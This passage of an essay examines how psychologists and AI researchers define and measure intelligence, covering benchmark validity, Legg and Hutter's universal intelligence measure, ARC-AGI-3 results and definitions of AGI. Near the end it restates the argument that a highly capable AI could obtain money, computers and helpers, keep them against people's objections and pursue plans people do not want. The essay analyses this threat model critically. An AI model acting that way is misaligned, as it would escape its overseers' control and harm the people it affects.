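Even when a construct is clearly defined, its scores can partly reflect something else, and the pattern of right and wrong answers sometimes shows this. One task in the bAbI benchmark is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports an analysis that grouped items together when the same models tended to get them right. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another,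 which should not have happened if only deduction mattered. Some models apparently favoured particular animals, perhaps because people are more often afraid of wolves than of sheep.

### Giving a human test to a machine

A test that works in one population may not work in another. Psychologists express this with the idea of measurement invariance. In its simplest form, a person's score is

score = a + b × ability + chance

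where b is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and a is the score someone would get with an ability of zero. The test is invariant if a and b are the same in every group, so that people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose that a child's score on an arithmetic test equals a + b × ability, with a = 20 and b = 2 for children taught in English, but a = 14 and b = 2 for newcomers who read English slowly. A child with an ability of 10 scores 40 in the first group and 34 in the second. Among the newcomers, the test still ranks children correctly and predicts their later arithmetic as well as it would if a were 20. But a teacher who compares the two groups will conclude that the newcomers are worse at arithmetic, when they are only slower at reading. Comparing the groups therefore requires separate evidence that children of equal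 ability get equal scores in both.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance in five sets of intelligence scores from different generations, including Dutch ones. They found that the tests were not invariant over time, so the gains Flynn had described could not simply be gains in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure.

People and computers differ from each other far more than two generations of Dutch people do. Some intelligence tests include repeating a list of digits, because people who can repeat long lists tend to do somewhat better on other mental tests. A tape recorder can repeat a million digits. Its score correctly measures how many digits it can repeat, but the link between repeating digits and reasoning was found in people, so the score isn't evidence that the recorder can reason.

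AI models are much more capable than tape recorders, but the same caution applies to exams they take. Examiners usually leave out what almost every candidate can do. A law exam does not test whether candidates notice that a client has changed the subject, because people who cannot do that rarely get as far as the exam. When a model passes, these untested abilities may matter, and the exam does not show whether the model has them. Scores can also understate a model's ability. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1 percent of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which some models find difficult, so a low score may reflect the format more than the subject.

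Bean and colleagues give another example from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. That does no harm when students take the test, but a model's results on such problems may not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

Cronbach and Meehl relayed a distinction between coaching that improves a pupil's schoolwork, which should raise the score on a valid test, and coaching that improves only the score. A language model may have seen a test's questions, or very similar ones, in training. When researchers wrote new problems resembling GSM8K's, some models did markedly worse on them, which suggests that part of their earlier success came from the second kind of coaching.

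The second condition is therefore that the test is used in a population where nobody has checked what its scores mean. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must examine validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and warn against simply transferring tests designed for people to AI systems. Researchers don't need a complete definition of the ability, but they need to say what it should correlate with in the new population, so that someone can check. For example, the analysis that exposed the problem with bAbI also found a group of items in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in many subjects, that seemed to require quantitative reasoning in several steps. Across models, scores on these items correlated more strongly with two other benchmarks of formal reasoning than did scores on items that seemed to require mainly recall. These results are convergent and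 discriminant evidence from machines, and collecting them did not require assuming that machines are like people.

### What was supposed to run out?

Ego depletion is the hypothesis that self-control uses up a limited supply of something, so that people who have just resisted one temptation are worse at resisting the next. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had eaten chocolates and cookies lasted about 19. A 2010 review combined 198 tests of the hypothesis and estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

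In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a test of whether using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Twenty-three laboratories followed the same plan, with 2,141 participants in total. Participants in the control group pressed a key whenever a word on a screen contained the letter "e". The others had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel or one letter away from one. Everyone then had to say which of three digits differed from the other two, ignoring its position. If the first task had used up self-control, the group that had to hold back should have done worse on the second. The groups differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

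Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs answered that the first task had not required self-control. In the older version on paper, participants first crossed out every "e" for several minutes and so formed a habit, which they had to override when the rule changed. The computer version left out this stage, so participants had little to resist. Hagger and Chatzisarantis pointed out that Baumeister had accepted the procedure beforehand, and that participants found the harder version more demanding. But a task such as long division can be demanding for most people without involving self-control.

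Cronbach and Meehl had pointed out 60 years earlier that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. Nobody could choose between these explanations in this case, because the theory did not specify which tasks use self-control. Other evidence suggested that the tasks had little in common. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined 282 samples and found that the kinds of laboratory tasks researchers use to measure self-control correlated with each other at only about 0.15 on average.

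Vohs then led a larger study, published in 2021, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Each laboratory used one of two procedures designed to use up self-control. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again too small to distinguish from zero in the planned analysis. This result is much harder to blame on the wrong task, because a leading defender of the hypothesis had helped choose the procedures. Researchers might have learned nearly as much from the 2016 experiment if they had agreed in advance which tasks would count.

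The definition mattered because the hypothesis was causal. If researchers only want to know whether people who do the letter task then do worse on the digit task, they don't need to know what either task measures. But to learn whether using self-control causes later failures of self-control, they have to know that their task changed self-control, and not boredom or annoyance.

Drug trials have the same difficulty. The 17-question Hamilton scale gives up to 6 of its 52 points for problems with sleep, and trials often find that an antidepressant lowers the total by only two or three points more than a placebo. A sedative could produce a difference of that size by improving sleep without affecting mood. Whether that would count as relieving depression depends on whether better sleep is part of recovery or only often accompanies it. *Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* describes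 a related problem in research on biological causes, where the association between depression and signs of inflammation in the blood depended on which depression scale researchers used.

The third condition is that someone uses the score to support a causal claim. They then have to say which part of the construct is supposed to be the cause or the effect, in enough detail that others can tell it apart from what merely comes with it.

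Researchers can also confuse the causes of differences among people with causes within one person. People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the statistical models behind most psychological tests concern only the differences among people. Even if g causes some people to score higher than others, it need not operate inside one person when she solves a problem. To claim that it does, a researcher has to study how individuals solve problems.

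### The case for measuring first

Someone could object that these conditions get the order backwards, because people arrive at better definitions by using imperfect measures. Cronbach and Meehl made this argument themselves, using the history of the thermometer (also Chang's example of epistemic iteration), and thought the same had happened with intelligence. Psychologists first trusted Binet's test because it agreed with teachers. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would look for some other explanation, such as the child's study habits or the teachers' prejudices.

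They are a little too confident about the child, since the teachers may have noticed something that the test leaves out. But the general argument is strong. Psychologists would never have discovered that depression scales disagree if they had waited for a definition before building any. Failed experiments on ego depletion also forced people to ask what counts as self-control. Dell and Rambachan see a similar benefit in having many AI-generated measures of the same thing, because a researcher choosing among them must say how they differ.

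Measuring first leads to better definitions only if researchers revise their measures. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that psychologists have published more than 280 measures of depression since 1918. The article describes an ideal in which each new set of data improves the concept, and the concept then improves the next instrument. But if the instruments assume different things from the start, their results cannot easily be combined, and nobody knows which concept the results should improve. Drug trials still use the scale Max Hamilton published in 1960, whereas physicists gave up the open thermoscope less than 60 years after learning that it also responded to the weather.

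The three conditions apply to what a person concludes from the scores, so researchers can still use a loosely defined construct. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar distinction. For a practitioner who will make decisions about people, they wrote, "the burden of proof is on the test". A psychologist developing a new test has more freedom and may privately decide that the theory is wrong if the test results contradict it. Cronbach and Meehl warned that this leads to delusion unless the psychologist then does more research with a better theory.

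## What does a precise definition of machine intelligence settle?

Keith Adams complained that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, compute its limits or test a system for its presence. Almost twenty years earlier, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) had tried to make this possible. In *Universal Intelligence*, they reduced the many informal definitions they had collected to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into an equation.

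### One equation

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing keys, and an environment as whatever responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. They think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

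Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
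- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of program, so simple environments count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and they point out that IQ tests already rely on it. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. Someone who answers 58 has made no mathematical mistake, but loses the mark for choosing a complicated rule over a simple one.

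The equation gives some sensible rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores lower than a very basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because Deep Blue can only play chess and the basic program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's hypothetical agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. So one can prove theorems about intelligence in this sense, and it has a known upper limit.

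Adams's third demand is harder to meet, because no computer can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually stop.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no regularity, and nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined "random" as "passes these twenty tests", a sequence with an obvious pattern could have passed all twenty. This is a good defence, and Thomson's definition of temperature supports it, since it referred to an ideal engine that nobody could build. But Thomson and Joule could work out how far a real gas departed from the ideal. Legg and Hutter suggest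 estimating Υ by trying an agent in a sample of randomly generated environments, and any such estimate depends on the language used to write the programs for those environments.

### The same agents in the opposite order

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze very briefly, while another language might need a page. A simplified example with only three environments, two agents and programs much shorter than real ones can show how this affects the score.

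| Environment | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Auction | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |

On machine 1 the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525

B: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.45

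On machine 2 the weights run the other way:

A: 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2625

B: 0.125 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6375

A is more intelligent than B on machine 1 and much less intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed in any way.

A theorem limits how much changing the machine can affect program length. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program first, so the shortest program grows by at most the length of the translator. A hundred extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a string of a trillion digits. But in the equation for Υ the length is an exponent, so a hundred bits can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Differences of only two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could change the relative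 intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose simple machines.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they proved that for some reference machines AIXI scores almost as low as an agent can. They define an environment that gives no reward, ever, to any agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward to every other agent. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets, say, 99.9 percent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. By a related argument, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine. Leike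 and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for banning rigged machines, although their designers agree that they are unnatural. One could require a short translator between any permitted machine and a standard one, but somebody has to choose the standard. The rule may also let bad machines through, because with a margin of one in a thousand, one of the rigged machines needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by comparing how easily each one imitates the others, and proved that his method has no solution.

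The same paper shows that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. So if every reference machine counts as an admissible reading of "intelligent", even "a person is more intelligent than a goldfish" fails the test of being true on every admissible reading.

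Essex and his colleagues ran into the same problem with averages of temperature, and the same reply applies here. A reference machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight to one malicious environment is not a serious interpretation of "intelligent". But climatologists could identify a few physically useful averages and check that they agreed. Nobody has a similar shortlist of reference machines, so anyone who ranks two real systems by Υ still has to defend the choice of machine.

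### How fast it learns

Muehlhauser's working definition divides an agent's power to achieve goals by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter disagree with that kind of definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they say their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from little data.

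The AI researcher François Chollet based his 2019 definition of intelligence on that sort of economy. He argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can increase it with more training data or built-in knowledge. Two programs might play chess equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a hundred million. Legg and Hutter's measure might score them about the same if chess was all that mattered, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided that its designers did not build the skill in. His full mathematical version measures experience and built-in knowledge by the length of programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

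ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to test machines, uses simpler wording. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation's current test, described by Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) in *ARC-AGI-3*, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

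Models improved very quickly on this test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the spring of 2026 two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent respectively. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in its best run, and ARC Prize's results page lists its successor, GPT-6.2, at 100 percent in November.

In one setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It was more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money. That setup cost about $17,000 on the foundation's semi-private set of games, while the human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Even if the set had contained a hundred games, one person's attempt at each would have cost less than $2,000. The energy a brain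 uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

The foundation counts actions because they show how much experience of a game a player needed, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet had in mind. That is a good reason, but the count leaves out what players brought to the game. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text, and the people had decades of experience and brains shaped by evolution. Someone who asks whether a model learns "as efficiently as a human" is entitled to know which of these count.

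The score also depended on how much information Astra kept between turns. With the foundation's standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model wrote, Astra got 62.7 percent. It got 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software, which also preserved its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came from a special setup of this kind. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

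When the foundation declined to call Astra AGI, it pointed out that the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thought that success on them did not prove AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. A definition that refers to "any skill a human can" acquire is far broader than any test, so passing this one could never settle whether a system meets the definition. Failing it would have been more informative, since people can learn these games.

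### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Marcus had also helped to write a rival definition, which comes with a list of tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count a system as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has, and is at least as good at using them. To decide what that includes, they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of factor analysis. They picked ten broad abilities from it, split each into narrower ones with sample tasks, and gave each of the ten an equal share of a total score. A system that reaches 100 percent is AGI. These were their results for two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025:

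| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately and fluently | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
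| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total of 57 percent illustrates how the method works, but it is not a measure of how close AI is now, because the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-5.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Anyone who accepts the list can therefore safely say that GPT-5 is more generally capable than GPT-4. The figure of 57 percent, however, depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions should get any credit towards general intelligence for speed. Under equal weights, a score of 90 percent for speed adds 9 points to the total even if the score for storing memories is zero.

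The ordinary average lets a strength make up for a gap, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. Other averages do so to different degrees, and the choice can change the total considerably. If each of GPT-5's ten results is treated as a percentage of full marks, general knowledge is 90 and working memory is 40. In the family of averages that Essex and his colleagues used for temperature, r = 1 is the ordinary average and gives a total of 57. Setting r = 2, which favours strengths, gives 65, and r = ½ gives 49. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten results multiplied together, is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. That total is defensible, because strengths can't always make up for a missing ability, just as an excellent engine can't make up for a car's missing wheels.

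The list of abilities was a choice as well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition omits the human theory's six physical or sensory domains, such as touch, smell and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Taking the list from an existing theory does have one advantage. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, a developer can't drop an ability from it after seeing that a model is bad at it. That paper also separates the theory, which is older than the argument about AGI, from later decisions about how to weight the abilities, how to adapt the tests to machines and who certifies the result. Evidence for the theory isn't evidence for those decisions. And since the ten abilities come from correlations among people, a machine's abilities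 may not divide up in the same way.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Hendrycks and his colleagues deliberately leave out economic value, and their definition doesn't make clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model that answered every question perfectly but never did anything on its own might be AGI by their definition but would not be by OpenAI's.

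### How the definitions do by Carnap's standards

Carnap required an explication to be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful, and simple, though he thought simplicity mattered only once the other three were satisfied.

None of the definitions closely matches everyday usage. Hendrycks and his colleagues come closest, because their list covers most of what people expect of an educated adult. Yet a blind professor could not score more than about 90 percent on it, and few people would say she lacks general intelligence. Chollet's definition fits the way people call a quick learner bright, but it does less to explain why they admire an old judge who learns slowly and understands every case thoroughly. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory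 input. Carnap allowed departures like these if they bring some benefit, as excluding whales from the fish did for zoologists.

Legg and Hutter's equation is by far the most exact of these definitions once someone names a reference machine. The ten-ability score is less exact. It is presented as a collection of tasks that testers can assess by hand with the best materials available, so two careful testers could reach different totals. The standard of acquiring "any skill a human can" is vaguer still, although the games used as a proxy for it have exact scores.

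Carnap judged a concept mainly by its fruitfulness, and the most exact definition of machine intelligence has mostly produced mathematics. The theorems about AIXI are real results, and so is the proof that the measure depends on the reference machine, which nobody could have given for an informal definition. But the definition gives little help to an engineer who wants to know whether one model is more intelligent than another.

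Chollet's approach has been more useful for that purpose, partly because it allowed a prediction to fail. Before releasing its games, ARC Prize expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they won. Astra disproved this within months. Hendrycks and his colleagues drew attention to a specific gap, in storing new memories, that impressive exam results had hidden. They say their total score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. It would be more fruitful if it predicted something comparable. So far none of the definitions supports anything like the range of general truths that zoologists found about fish.

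Simplicity hardly affects the comparison. The list of abilities is much easier to apply than the equation, even though the list runs to several pages and the equation fits on one line.

### Do definitions of intelligence depend on values?

Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. A second agent spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds. Which agent did better depends on how much the future matters compared with the present, and we can't determine that by learning more about the agents. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate at which to discount the future by requiring that the total reward in every environment be no more than 1. As they acknowledge, this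 builds the preference between early and late rewards into the environments.

*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that all definitions of AGI contain choices of this sort, and that their makers often present them as technical matters. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI's charter counts work that is "economically valuable", so paid childcare counts but looking after one's own children does not. Equal weights imply that auditory processing matters as much as reasoning. Chollet openly calls the task weights in his formula subjective. Legg and Hutter had claimed that their measure depends on no subjective criteria, but Hutter's later paper contradicts this.

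A score for machine intelligence can be objective once its weights are chosen, although some critics deny this. Statisticians also have to choose which goods a consumer price index covers, but whether the prices of those goods rose is then a question of fact that they can get wrong. The choice of weights also doesn't matter when every reasonable set ranks two systems in the same order, as with GPT-4 and GPT-5. But people with different interests may reasonably want different weights, and a definition can't settle whose to use. For example, a hospital buying a system to read scans and a school that wants a patient tutor have no reason to use the same weights.

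### Forecasts and contracts

Small changes of wording can greatly change the date people forecast for an event. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave that an even chance by 2116.

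The two forecasts are 69 years apart, and the difference in meaning can't justify the gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. A 2016 survey found the same pattern, with estimates of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. Someone who reports only that researchers expect "human-level AI" by a certain year could be citing either date. Readers need the exact wording of the questions to notice the inconsistency, but that wording did not make the researchers' answers consistent. The forecasts also describe opinion in 2023, before most of the progress that has made such questions urgent.

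The forecasting site Metaculus used more precise definitions because it eventually has to judge which forecasts were right. One of its questions was about "weakly general" AI, defined as a system that could pass a Turing test and a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Another question required a harder conversation test and the ability to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters gave later dates for the second question. A reader who thinks robotics has nothing to do with intelligence can tell from the wording that the second forecast isn't useful to her.

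The definition of AGI once had financial consequences too. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technology, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Both companies therefore had a reason to care which models were AGI, and the charter's phrase about most economically valuable work would have been hard to apply in court. Their 2023 agreement seems to address this problem with a profit test, which concerned systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. The companies could still have disagreed about whether a system had that ability before it earned the money.

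In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, would last until 2032 regardless of the panel's verdict. The announcement did not include the definition the panel would use.

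The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) published new terms on 27 April. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" a little over four months later. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Under the previous autumn's terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and lawyers for both companies would have wanted to know exactly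 what he meant. The companies avoided that argument without publicly agreeing on what AGI is. They instead tied the payments and the licence to dates, such as the end of 2030, which can be verified without a panel of experts.

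## Do claims about advanced AI depend on the word "intelligence"?

Once OpenAI and Microsoft tied their payments to dates, they no longer had to agree on what AGI was. We can test an argument in a similar way, by removing the disputed word and seeing what is left. If the claim that machines may surpass and endanger people cannot be made without the word "intelligence", then doubts about the word are also reasons to doubt the danger.

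### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers calls this test the method of elimination. His paper *Verbal Disputes* begins with William James's story of a squirrel clinging to a tree. A man walks round the tree, but the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, which he does, or being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, which he doesn't. People can give opposite answers while agreeing about every step the man took, so their dispute is verbal.

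Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only verbal by barring the contested word and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. If they can, and what they state isn't just another disagreement about words, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably only verbal. Astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit, for example, have little left to argue about once they stop using the word "planet". But two philosophers who stop using the term "free will" may still disagree about whether people deserve punishment for acts that earlier causes made inevitable.

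Chalmers suggests numbering rival answers to a question of the form "What is X?" If we call Haier's set of mental abilities intelligence₁ and Sternberg's skill at making the best of one's life intelligence₂, both men can agree that the brilliant mathematician with the ruined life has plenty of intelligence₁ and little intelligence₂. They may still disagree about whether schools should teach intelligence₁ or intelligence₂, and that would be worth arguing about.

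The method has exceptions. If a language's only moral word were "good", its speakers could not restate a moral disagreement without that word, yet the disagreement might be real. Sometimes the word itself matters, as in a law or a contract. While money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, the two companies could not dismiss the question of what "AGI" meant as merely verbal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, recommends the same exercise and names it after the party game Taboo, in which a player might have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "hit". *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book, quotes his account of a panel where the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that would include a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to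 Alpha Centauri. Lanier could have said yes, but refusing to call the program intelligent would not change what it could do.

The chapter replaces "intelligence" with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which amounts to Muehlhauser's working definition. The definition divides by resources because ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would help anyone achieve more goals without making them cleverer. But the new phrase is nearly as abstract as the old word, and Yudkowsky himself warns players against inventing a new word to use instead. A better replacement is a list of things a machine can do, such as finding flaws in software or persuading a stranger to lend it money.

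### The argument without the word

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. Later writers, including Bostrom, added that these machines could be very powerful and might have goals that conflict with ours.

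| With the word | Without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may become more intelligent than people. | Machines may outdo the best people at programming, research, planning and persuasion. | Keeps its force, but needs evidence for each ability |
| A more intelligent machine could build one more intelligent still. | A machine better than people at AI research could build one that is better again at AI research. | Keeps its force, but not the speed of an "explosion" |
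| Greater intelligence would give machines power over people. | A machine with these abilities could obtain money, computers and helpers, and keep them if people objected. | Loses most of its force until someone explains how |
| An intelligent machine might not share people's goals. | A machine that is good at carrying out plans might carry out plans that people do not want. | Keeps its force and becomes clearer |

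MIRI made a similar attempt in 2017 in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which answered his complaint about woolly definitions. MIRI accepted that an argument fails if a word changes meaning between premises, but knew of no example in Bostrom's work. It treated vagueness as a separate problem and found that paraphrasing "general intelligence" changes the debate little. Its own paraphrase starts from the fact that humans build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, and mice do not. Humans cannot have evolved a separate ability for each, since their ancestors had no submarines, so some of their problem-solving abilities must be very general. Those abilities help with strategy and invention, which help people win conflicts. Computers might gain the same abilities, and people can redesign and copy computers much more easily than brains.

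This is a good answer to the charge of equivocation. A critic could also reject the term "problem-solving", but would then have to reject even a phrase as concrete as "building a submarine".

Many claims about present AI can be made without the word "intelligence". For example, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people to finish a level of ARC-AGI-3. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed models released up to 2025 and found that scores on the MATH benchmark rose by about 34 percentage points a year. Someone who thinks no machine could ever be intelligent can accept both findings.

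Replacing the word "intelligence" with a list of abilities removes a reason to expect abilities that aren't on the list. People who hear that a machine is more intelligent than any engineer will expect it to be good at politics too. If they hear only that it programs better than any engineer, they have no reason to expect this unless they also know that programming and political skill go together in machines.

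Good's step from one machine to the next requires only that a machine be better than people at AI research, so a machine that was bad at diplomacy could still start the process. But the step does not establish how far the process would go. If each generation of machines is 10 percent better at research than the last, then after 20 generations they are 6.7 times as good as at the start. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case the total improvement never reaches 22 percent. We can't tell which of these would happen by thinking about what intelligence is, but researchers could measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next.

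### How large is the advantage?

The blogger Alexander Kruel used the method of elimination against those who worry about AI. In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), he took the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, and removed the reference to superhuman intelligence. He thought the prediction was just as informative without it, and that replacing "intelligence" with "magic" changed nothing either.

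Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, answered that "intelligent" explains things the same way "fast" does. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or other animals that weren't trying. Saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out luck, a bigger army and better weapons. A biologist could explain the cheetah's speed by its muscles, but "it was fast" would still be an explanation.

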